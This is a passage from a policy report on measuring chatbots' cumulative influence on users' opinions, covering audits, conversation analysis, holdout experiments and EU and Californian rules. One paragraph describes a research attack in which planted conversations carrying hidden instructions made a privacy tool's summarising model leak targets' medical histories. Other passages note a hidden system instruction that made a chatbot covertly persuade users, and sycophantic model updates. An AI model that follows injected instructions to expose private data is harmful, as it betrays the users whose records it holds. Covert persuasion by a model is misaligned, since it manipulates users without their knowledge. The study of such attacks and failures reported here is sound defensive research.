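A threshold could also depend on how many people a product will influence. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a step in this direction, including one example threshold that a model crosses when malicious users use it to significantly increase the spread of misinformation. They set the limits at an x% increase in reach and a y% level of engagement but don't specify x or y. They also recommend weighing a model's test scores against how far its output could spread, with stricter limits for areas such as health care than for houseplant advice. A developer might accept factual errors from a model that helps novelists, but not from the same model on a social media platform.

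The proposal has two large gaps as a test for accumulated harm. First, its main misinformation threshold covers only "immediate severe harms", so it would exclude slow changes in belief, much as OpenAI's criteria do. This is surprising because Raman and colleagues expect the most likely insidious risks to come from the cumulative effects of widely used systems. Second, the threshold covers only false or inaccurate information, but in the study of Facebook links about vaccines, stories that fact-checkers had not flagged did far more damage in total than the flagged ones.

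A rule based on the formula for net shift could cover slow and truthful influence as well. The developer would set a limit on the number of changed minds and divide it by the number of people exposed:

highest permitted e = limit ÷ (N × q)

With an invented limit of 5,000 changed minds, and assuming that all the influence points the same way, the results would be:

| People exposed (N × q) | Highest permitted chance of changing each person's mind (e) |
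|---|---|
| 1,000 | No restriction |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 2.5 million | 0.2% |
| 25 million | 0.02% |

The hypothetical mass product reached 2.5 million people and changed the minds of 0.5% of them, or 12,500 people, so it would fail. The small campaign would pass because it changed the minds of only 200 people, 20% of its 1,000 targets. A threshold on e alone, the share of people whose minds changed, gave the opposite result. But the campaign's targets might all be election officials, so a sensible rule would keep a separate limit on peak capability.

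For large products, the permitted effect would be too small to measure before release. If about half of people already agree with a position, detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points takes about a million people in each group. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand would reduce that number, but probably only to a few hundred thousand. The developer would have to estimate the effect from smaller studies and then check the estimate during a staged rollout.

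The company could repeat the calculation each time its number of users doubled, or when a new feature brought a sensitive subject into more conversations. It would have to include every product that uses the same model, since otherwise it could stay below the limit by splitting one chatbot into several brands. Counting users is practical, and European law already uses such counts to impose extra duties on very large online platforms. It is much harder to count how many users encounter a particular kind of influence.

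Someone would also have to decide which changed minds count towards the limit. A chatbot that talked 5,000 people out of a conspiracy theory should not fail for that reason, but a rule that ignored every change the chatbot's maker considered beneficial would be easy to abuse. The company could avoid some of this problem by limiting the total shift in either direction on contested political questions and judging shifts on factual questions by accuracy.

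## Measuring accumulated influence in a deployed product

A limit on how many minds a product changes is useful only if somebody can measure the changes after release. User complaints exposed the problems with the GPT-4o update and Grok's replies about South Africa because the behaviour was strange, but a slight shift in opinion gives users no reason to complain.

Drug regulators have long faced the same problem. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 infants whose bowel had folded into itself after vaccination, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is rare and easy to recognise. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years although it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. These are common in older people, so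 no doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused. In 2004, a randomised trial with about 2,600 patients established that the drug raised the risk.

Reports from users can similarly reveal a delusion like Allan Brooks's. A slow political drift would be more like the heart attacks, and finding it takes deliberate measurement:

| Question | Method | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| What does the product say? | Ask it the same questions repeatedly | Direction (b) |
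| How often do users encounter it? | Count in conversation logs | Reach and share exposed (N, q) |
| What does it do to them? | Survey randomly assigned groups of users | Average effect over all users (q × e) |
| Does the effect last? | Survey the same people again | Share that survives (r) |

### Asking the product the same questions

Output audits are the cheapest of these measurements and need no user data. An auditor sends a fixed set of prompts to the product every day and looks for changes in the answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this kind on 12 models, run almost daily from July to November 2024. The researchers wrote 573 questions about candidates, issues and voting and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat".

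The answers to some questions should change with the news, while the answers to others should stay the same. If an answer of the second kind changes, the likely cause is a change to the model. Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no announced update. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions.

A change counts as a warning only if it exceeds the model's normal variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an audit that measured this variation by running identical prompts twice a day. Chatbots' ratings of presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points. But ratings for a quarter of the actions drifted much more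 than average, so a stable average can hide a large change on a few subjects.

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot says. In a test on 100 opening messages from real conversations, their chatbot brought up basic income 30% of the time when a hidden instruction told it to support the policy and 23% when the instruction told it to oppose it. A few dozen questions about jobs and money would have revealed the instruction, but questions about abortion probably would not have. Asking the chatbot about its instructions might not have helped, because the default model kept them secret in tests.

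Audits also need long conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to a first question and a first request to choose. After a second request, it answered 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. A one-question audit would have found that it rarely takes sides. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks of repeated use, a change that a fresh test account would not show. Auditors could therefore maintain some simulated users with long histories. They should also save every answer, since Grok 3 is no longer available to answer questions that the original audit left out.

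The audit has to test the finished product. In the eight-week experiment, a second model removed some clumsy mentions of basic income before participants saw the reply, so testing the main model alone would have mismeasured what participants read. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that its system prompts include instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation, so an auditor who queries the model without them is testing something slightly different from the product.

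Anthropic also tests its models for even-handedness before each launch and has published the method and prompts. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. These scores are useful for comparing versions, but a model with a high average could still be consistently slanted on one subject. A company could also train its model to do well on the published prompts. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that auditors cannot use a fixed survey to search for the worst answers, so auditors also need some unpublished prompts that change.

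### Counting exposure

An audit can show that a product is slanted, but not whether anyone encounters the slant. To find that out, the company has to count exposures in its logs, preferably per user. The useful figures are the share of users exposed at least once, the number of exposures per person, how recent they were, and the direction of the slant.

Counting topics is fairly simple. Velez and colleagues searched their platform's logs for election terms and the names of candidates and ballot measures. They counted a common surname only if the same message also mentioned an office or an election, and they excluded messages written by the platform itself. They found that 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) were about the midterms. Anyone can check such a rule, but it misses political questions phrased in unexpected words and does not assess the answers.

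The direction of influence needs to be counted separately, because balanced instructions can still produce more influence one way than the other. In the eight-week experiment, the instructions for and against basic income were mirror images, but arguments in favour were easier to work into conversations. People whose chatbot supported the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot opposed it. If equal numbers of users had received each instruction, and every mention had been equally persuasive, 62.5% of the influence would have favoured basic income, giving a net share, b, of 0.25.

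Monitoring for misuse cannot replace these counts. In Anthropic's September sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.002% of requests, or roughly five conversations, broke its election rules. About 14,000 conversations touched on politics. A company that looked only for rule-breaking would miss nearly all the conversations in which ordinary influence could occur.

The company also has to sample continuously because political use rises sharply around elections, as Anthropic found on Election Day. Small daily samples are enough for common subjects but not for rare ones. If a sample contains 25 conversations in a category, the margin of error is about 10 conversations either way, so even a 30% increase could be due to chance.

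### Analysing conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers, so having staff read thousands of conversations would be a serious intrusion. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to avoid this. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations.
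2. A model answers the same set questions about each one. A question can be open, such as what task the user is working on, or multiple choice. The model has instructions to leave out private details.
3. Software turns each open answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. It simply tallies the multiple-choice answers.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
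5. Another model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
6. A further model checks the descriptions and removes groups that reveal private information.

Researchers see only the descriptions and counts. To measure influence, they could ask whether the assistant argued for or against a political position without being asked to, with the answers "for", "against" and "neither" for each position of interest. The analysis would be affordable. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so analysing 250,000 every day for a year would cost about $45,000.

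The system assigned 94% of nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations to the right topic, but that is weak evidence of how well it can judge persuasion. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the original tests did not validate judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. A company could test whether the system detects persuasion by mixing in artificial conversations with a known slant and checking how many it finds.

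Anthropic describes several other sources of error:

- **Forced answers.** A model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. The question needs an option such as "nothing notable".
- **Overstated harm.** The instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, so simple agreement with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy" in a description.
- **Poor fit.** About 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their group.
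- **Unstable groups.** Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a change in a group's size may mean nothing. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is.
- **Mixed topics.** About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each belongs to only one group. A brief political remark in a conversation about travel could easily disappear.

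Mistakes in a question's wording are especially hard to find because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

A constant error rate matters less when the company is trying to detect change. If the system wrongly flags 1% of conversations both before and after an update, the difference between the two rates is still correct. But an update that makes a chatbot warmer or more talkative could change the error rate, so the company should repeat the check with artificial conversations after each major update.

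### Influence that conversation records miss

Each of Anthropic's studies with outside researchers drew a new random sample, so none could follow a person over time. Sharma and colleagues faced the same limit. If a chatbot made one mildly slanted remark a week to the same user, each conversation would look harmless on its own.

How to measure accumulated influence is partly a choice about privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and can link results to accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see them. Tamkin and colleagues report that this exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) shows a less intrusive way to study use over time. Filters removed identifying details from Bing Copilot conversations and models classified the conversations. The researchers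 analysed only the classifications and other simple measurements, and published only aggregates covering more than 200 users. A company could similarly keep a running count of each user's exposures without keeping the text for this purpose.

Following a person across products is harder. The outside studies covered only individual Claude customers, excluding business accounts and apps that other companies build on the model. Someone might use one chatbot at work, another at home and a third through a search engine, and no company would see all of these conversations. Volunteers could donate their histories from all three, but people who volunteer might differ from other users.

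Clio also finds only patterns that many conversations share. Raising the minimum group size protects privacy better but hides more of the rare harms. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies.

The existing privacy protections may not be strong enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. The planted text contained hidden instructions to include the target's details in the group's description. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial target conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system, because an attacker would not know when it was sampling and the random sample would include few planted conversations. Its outside privacy testers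 could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not rule out attackers who learn about a study in advance.

*Urania* (2025) proposes differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no one person's data can noticeably change the result. The method is difficult to apply to free-text descriptions but easy to apply to counts. If each person can change a count by at most one, noise of a few units gives strong protection and hardly affects a count of 14,000. Monitoring for influence relies mostly on such counts, so it could protect privacy better than open-ended research does.

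### Holdout groups and surveys

A company can tell from its logs that users saw an argument, but not that it changed their minds. To measure that, it needs to keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version when it updates the product for everyone else. After some weeks, it asks both groups the same questions. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference in their answers beyond normal sampling error is evidence that the update caused it.

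Like the eight-week experiment, such a test should compare everyone in each group, including people who never discussed the subject. It should also survey people beforehand so the company can measure changes from each person's starting point.

The two groups must also answer the survey at similar rates. If the new version annoys people who disagree with it and they ignore the survey, the users who do answer will seem to have moved towards its position. Velez and colleagues got answers from about 81% of people in every group, and the rates differed by less than half a percentage point. But they paid participants $10 for the final survey, and a pop-up question in an ordinary app would probably get a much lower response rate.

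In 2010, Facebook used a very large holdout to measure whether a message could increase voting. On the day of the American midterms, it showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted, and showed no message to about 600,000 others. Researchers checked public records to see who had voted, and estimated that the message brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. They did not need a survey, but the records show only whether someone voted, so the researchers could not use them to detect a change of party.

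The effect on friends can also make the test underestimate influence, because users of a new version may persuade people in the holdout group and make the two groups more alike. A company can reduce this problem by assigning each city to a single version, but people in the same city resemble one another, so each person adds less information. With 1,000 respondents per city and a correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same city, the test needs about 11 times as many people as one that assigns people individually.

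### How many people a test needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual estimate is:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues found:

2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.034² = 15.68 ÷ 0.001156 ≈ 13,600

Surveying people before the test reduces the number needed per group because it accounts for differences that already existed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of c, the company can multiply the number by 1 − c². A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.36, which leaves about 4,900 people per group.

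Measuring an effect on votes requires more people. When half of voters say yes, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5, so a change of one percentage point is only 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 SD.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, as in one open conversation about basic income | 120 |
| 0.034 SD, with an earlier survey (correlation 0.8) | 4,900 |
| 0.034 SD, without an earlier survey | 13,600 |
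| A change from 50% to 51% in a vote share | 39,200 |

Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each person's opinion. Judging by their margin of error, these improved precision about as much as a single earlier survey with a correlation of about 0.9 with the final measurement. They would still have needed about 2,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, but their groups had roughly 1,150 and 1,400. A repeat of the experiment with the same group sizes would detect an effect that small only about half the time.

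Low exposure greatly increases the sample a test needs. If an argument moves people by 0.068 SD but only a tenth of users encounter it, the average effect is 0.0068 SD, and the test needs about 340,000 people per group. Surveying only people who encounter the subject would help, but the company must select them the same way in both groups. It could run both versions in the background for every user and include a user from the first moment when the two versions' answers would have differed. Later moments are less reliable, because by then the versions may have led people into different conversations.

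Outsiders would struggle to recruit enough people. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants. At the same rates, getting 13,600 final responses per group would take about 53 million invitations, but the voter files in their three states had only 12.1 million usable addresses. Using their six earlier measurements would have lowered the number of invitations needed to around 11 million. They also had to build their own chatbot, because they could not change what ChatGPT or Claude told its users.

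A company with 50 million users could hold out 1% of them, or 500,000 people. If 5% of those answered both surveys, it would have 25,000 respondents and could easily find as many in the other group. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.034 SD, and perhaps a one-point change in a vote if the earlier survey predicts votes well. Only large developers, or researchers working with them, can run such tests. A company with 20,000 users cannot, though its total influence is also likely to be small unless its users are unusually powerful.

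### Following the effect over time

To learn whether an effect lasts, the company has to survey people again after the exposure ends. If half of an effect of 0.034 SD remains, detecting the remaining 0.017 SD requires four times as many people as detecting the original effect, or about 54,000 per group without an earlier survey. Many people also stop answering. In the smaller social media test on their platform, Velez and colleagues had 2,922 responses at first and 2,504 three weeks later.

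Comparing users of the new version with users of the old one is not enough to distinguish fading from build-up. If the difference in their opinions stays the same for three months, the effect of each exposure may be fading while new exposures replace it, or the first exposure may have had a lasting effect and later ones none. A third group could use the new version for a month and then return to the old one. If their opinions moved back while those of people still using the new version stayed shifted, repeated exposure would be maintaining the effect.

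The company should commit to the later survey before it sees the first result, because a monitoring system is meant to track small effects across millions of users. Velez and colleagues cancelled their later survey, which was understandable for a research team with limited money.

### When nobody is unexposed

A holdout group that keeps the old version of a chatbot measures the effect of an update, not the effect of chatbots in general. If the old and new versions share a slant, comparing them won't reveal it. For example, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 would have been a flawed baseline because it was itself too sycophantic. Once nearly everyone uses some chatbot, there may be no natural comparison group.

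One remedy is to keep a holdout from the start. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it randomly kept some users on the chronological one, and the company's researchers could still compare the two groups years later. They found that the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of seven countries. They measured only what people saw, so the results don't show whether the feed changed anyone's beliefs.

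Another method is to pay people to stop using the product. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran this kind of study with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, some of whom gave up their accounts for six weeks. The effects on polarisation and on opinions of the candidates were close to zero. Facebook users who stopped may have been slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who stop using a chatbot also lose its accurate information, and their friends keep using it, so this method measures the effect of the whole product in a society it has already shaped.

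Comparing two products may not show whether one is harmful or the other is protective. In a trial published in 2000, patients who took the painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients who took another painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer argued that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial settled the question by comparing Vioxx with a placebo.

Political questions have no obvious neutral answer to use as a control. A refusal gives users less information, and equal space for both sides can mislead them when the evidence favours one. In the daily audit of presidential actions, Gemini and Claude models differed more from other chatbots on the same day than from their own answers 25 days earlier, so using another company's chatbot as the neutral baseline could strongly affect the result. A company can instead compare its product with several baselines and report all the results.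 On factual questions, it can measure whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

### False alarms

A company that tests its product's influence on 100 political subjects, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, will get about five false alarms even if the product has no influence. It can demand stronger evidence for each subject, but keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.034 SD from 13,600 to about 32,300 people per group. Screening all the subjects first and retesting only the flagged ones with new people needs a smaller sample. On average, only one false alarm in 20 would recur in the second test.

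Checking the results every week raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance to be wrong. American vaccine safety monitors use statistical rules that account for repeated checks. In 2008, their weekly monitoring helped reveal that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one more fever seizure per 2,300 children than two separate injections did. But a seizure is a clear event that appears in medical records within days, and a change of opinion leaves no such record, so a similar system for chatbots would be slower and less certain.

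### Consent and self-measurement

For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the share of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to test whether emotions spread online. The effects were at most about 0.02 standard deviations. When the study appeared in 2014, it caused a public outcry because the company had relied on its general data policy instead of asking users for specific consent. The journal later published a statement of concern.

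Holding back an ordinary update is easier to justify, since the holdout group keeps a product it already uses. Deliberately giving people a slanted chatbot requires their explicit consent, which may weaken the effect by putting them on guard. A company should not withhold a fix for a known harm just to keep its comparison group, and it should set a level of harm at which it will stop the test.

Developers have an incentive to choose measurements that make their products look good. A holdout that measured only whether users liked the product and came back would repeat the mistake of OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. Registering the questions and analyses in advance makes selective reporting easier to notice. Velez and colleagues registered theirs and listed six departures from their plan, including the cancelled survey.

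Registration doesn't stop a company from changing the product during the test. In the autumn of 2020, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant effect on their political attitudes. Outside researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation in its ordinary feed during part of the study. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ordinary one, and the result may not apply to the version people normally used.

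## Who sees the measurements and who must act

With a pre-deployment gate, the model stays unreleased by default if the tests go badly or nobody finishes them, so delay prevents harm. Monitoring covers a product that is already in use and stays in use until somebody decides to change it, so any harm continues during a delay. A company could measure a political drift among its users quite accurately and still do nothing about it.

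Monitoring can serve some of a gate's purpose only if the company or a regulator settles four things in advance: the result that triggers action, the deadline, the response, and the person with authority to impose that response on the team that runs the product.

| Element | Gate for weapons and cyberattacks | Monitoring for influence, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding that the model has reached a published threshold | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published none |
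| Deadline | The release date | Dates for some reports, none for a correction |
| Response | Safeguards or no release | Largely the company's choice |
| Authority | The company's leadership | The company's leadership, with some powers for regulators in the EU |

When OpenAI withdrew the worst version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it had an older version to restore and people who could order the change, but apparently no set trigger for ordering it. Without one, OpenAI acted quickly on a glaring fault but left a milder one in place for months.

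A complete rule might work like this, with invented numbers. If a holdout test shows that an update has moved users by more than 0.03 SD towards one side of a contested political question, the company stops giving the update to more people and repeats the test on new users. If the second test confirms the result, the company restores the old version within seven days, unless a board outside the product team publishes its reasons for keeping the new one. This makes withdrawal the default, as it is with a gate. The rule would still be slow. If each test took eight weeks, users who already had the update would keep it for about four months.

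### Outside researchers at Anthropic

A company that measures its own product's influence may not like the result, so it matters who else can see the data. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude. It believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

Each group of researchers chose its own questions. Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool then applied them to about 250,000 conversations per group, all from April and May. The researchers saw only categories and percentages.

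- Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. In more than half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.
- Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using Claude. When Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back.
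- METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models save more.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the ground most open to abuse, since a company can easily come to believe an unwelcome result is wrong. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones it had changed and why. It published the aggregate data from all three projects, although only the Stanford group had finished its write-up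 by then.

The pilot shows that outsiders can ask their own questions without reading anyone's conversations. But none of the three groups measured whether Claude changed what people believe. The Stanford result is the most relevant, because people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money, where bad advice can do damage. The Oxford result is a correlation, so Claude's warmth may have cheered people up, or cheerful people may have drawn warmer replies. Measuring Claude's influence would have required a holdout test, which the pilot did not include.

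Anthropic also chose the three groups and can end the programme at any time. It found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

### How researchers lost access to social media data

Social media companies once opened their data voluntarily too. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that around 2017 they started letting outside researchers use internal data in the hope of preventing harm. Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics at about that time. In the United States no law required this access, and the companies later withdrew much of it:

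- In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how it targeted political advertisements.
- In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics to its API, the interface through which software collects posts, and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.
- In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

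Researchers who lose access to a social network's data can still collect public posts by hand, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. As Belli notes, outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow and difficult.

### Duties for services with 45 million users

Europe has made some of this access a legal right. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had joined this group. It is the first AI chatbot to do so, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The extra duties start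 by January 2027, so OpenAI was still preparing for them in early December 2026.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, reasoning that it is a "hybrid service" that talks with users and also searches the web for them (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The designation is based on the 159.1 million Europeans who use the search function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that these users are only part of ChatGPT's audience and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that chat could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Whether chat is covered matters because much of the conversation that worries researchers, such as advice about a quarrel or encouragement of a delusion, needs no web search.

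Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the risks of its service every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. It must also do so before launching any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. This second duty applies to product changes that capability thresholds miss, such as a much longer memory. But OpenAI would initially decide which functions qualify, and it could launch them without waiting for approval.

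The company must then reduce the risks it has found and undergo a yearly independent audit. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that companies select their own auditors. The European Commission explains in a set of answers for companies that they must send it their risk and audit reports, including those made before a launch, without undue delay after completing them.

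The public waits much longer than regulators to read a service's risk assessment. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audits were due in late August and early September 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would be due around the start of 2028, and the public version of its risk report would follow some months later. Regulators could read OpenAI's assessment before France's presidential election, due in April 2027, but voters and most researchers probably could not.

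Researchers can also apply for data themselves, and the company must provide it if a regulator approves them and their project contributes to understanding risks of this kind. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Unlike Anthropic's pilot, the law doesn't let the company pick the researchers. But the right covers data and not experiments, so researchers might obtain the results of a holdout test that OpenAI had run but could not make OpenAI run one.

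The DSA will also require OpenAI to publish a searchable collection of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT. OpenAI began showing these in 31 markets in August 2026 and matches them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers give OpenAI hints about the conversations in which they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints, since they would show whether a company can ask to appear in conversations where someone describes an illness. OpenAI may reply that the hints describe topics, whereas the law covers the targeting of groups of people.

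Experience with older platforms gives some reason for doubt. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, reviewed the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025 and found no substantive progress on elections and public debate. The platforms still described these risks mainly as the work of "bad actors", much as OpenAI uses influence operations as its example of manipulation. A company can therefore file a report every year without examining how its own design affects ordinary users.

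Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission issued its first fine for breaking the DSA, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than two years after the DSA's duties began to apply to the first services. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, its owner Elon Musk and xAI challenged the fine in court in February.

### Reach and manipulation in the AI Act

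The DSA regulates services, while the EU's AI Act regulates the models inside them. The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that also has a significant effect on the market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable negative effects on, for example, health or society. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and would include a model for either its capabilities or its reach.

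In practice, the amount of computation used to train a model mostly determines whether the duties apply to it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models, and the number of registered users is one of the criteria it must consider. A model below that threshold with a huge audience could therefore come under the duties, but only if the Commission decides to include it.

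In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue almost entirely from accumulated exposure. They stress that a biased model need not be especially capable to do harm once millions of people use it. They consider such risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but "almost certainly materialising right now". That is more confident than the evidence allows. Some widely used models are almost certainly biased, but researchers have hardly begun to measure how those biases affect users' opinions.

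Röttger and colleagues propose that every large provider report each month how many people use each model. A regulator would then add up each model's figures across all the companies that offer it. Suppose ten apps run on the same model and each has five million European users. None comes near the DSA's threshold, but the model reaches up to 50 million people. The proposal covers only N in the formula for net shift. By design, it excludes what people talk about, so it would not measure q, the share who encounter any influence.

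The study also found that the third draft of the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments under the AI Act, gave little weight to reach. Independent experts completed the final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes the code as voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

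Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that the final Code names as needing particular attention. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the Code must write scenarios of how each risk could arise, analyse the risk with methods that include monitoring after release, and decide whether it is acceptable. But the Code describes manipulation as a "strategic" distortion of what people believe or do, so an unintended bias may fall outside it, however many users the bias reaches.

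The Code contains parts of a working trigger. In one of its example safeguards, described by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company first offers a model to registered users and widens access only after successful monitoring. The Code also requires companies to say who oversees, owns and monitors each risk, and who checks that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that these people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Whether any of them can withdraw an update against the product team's wishes still depends on the company.

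Companies must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. A user's breakdown after weeks of delusional conversation might qualify, but a slow change in political opinion has no moment at which an incident occurs. Latham & Watkins note that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting partly open.

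These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

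The Commission's known questions to AI companies so far concern dangers other than persuasion. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, recounts that a member of the European Parliament had complained that the EU learned of the most prominent incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, from a company blog post. If regulators can learn so late about a computer break-in, they are unlikely to be told promptly about a slight slant in a chatbot's answers.

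### American rules on companion chatbots

The United States has no federal equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group wants a legal duty of care that would require companies to evaluate their products for risks to minors and publish the results.

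California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers products designed to meet a person's social needs, regardless of how many users they have. As enacted, it requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting in July 2027. They must say how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office then publishes the figures.

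This disclosure duty is real but narrow. The number of referrals could rise because more users are in distress or because the company has become better at noticing distress. The report also does not cover dependence on the chatbot or false beliefs the chatbot has encouraged.

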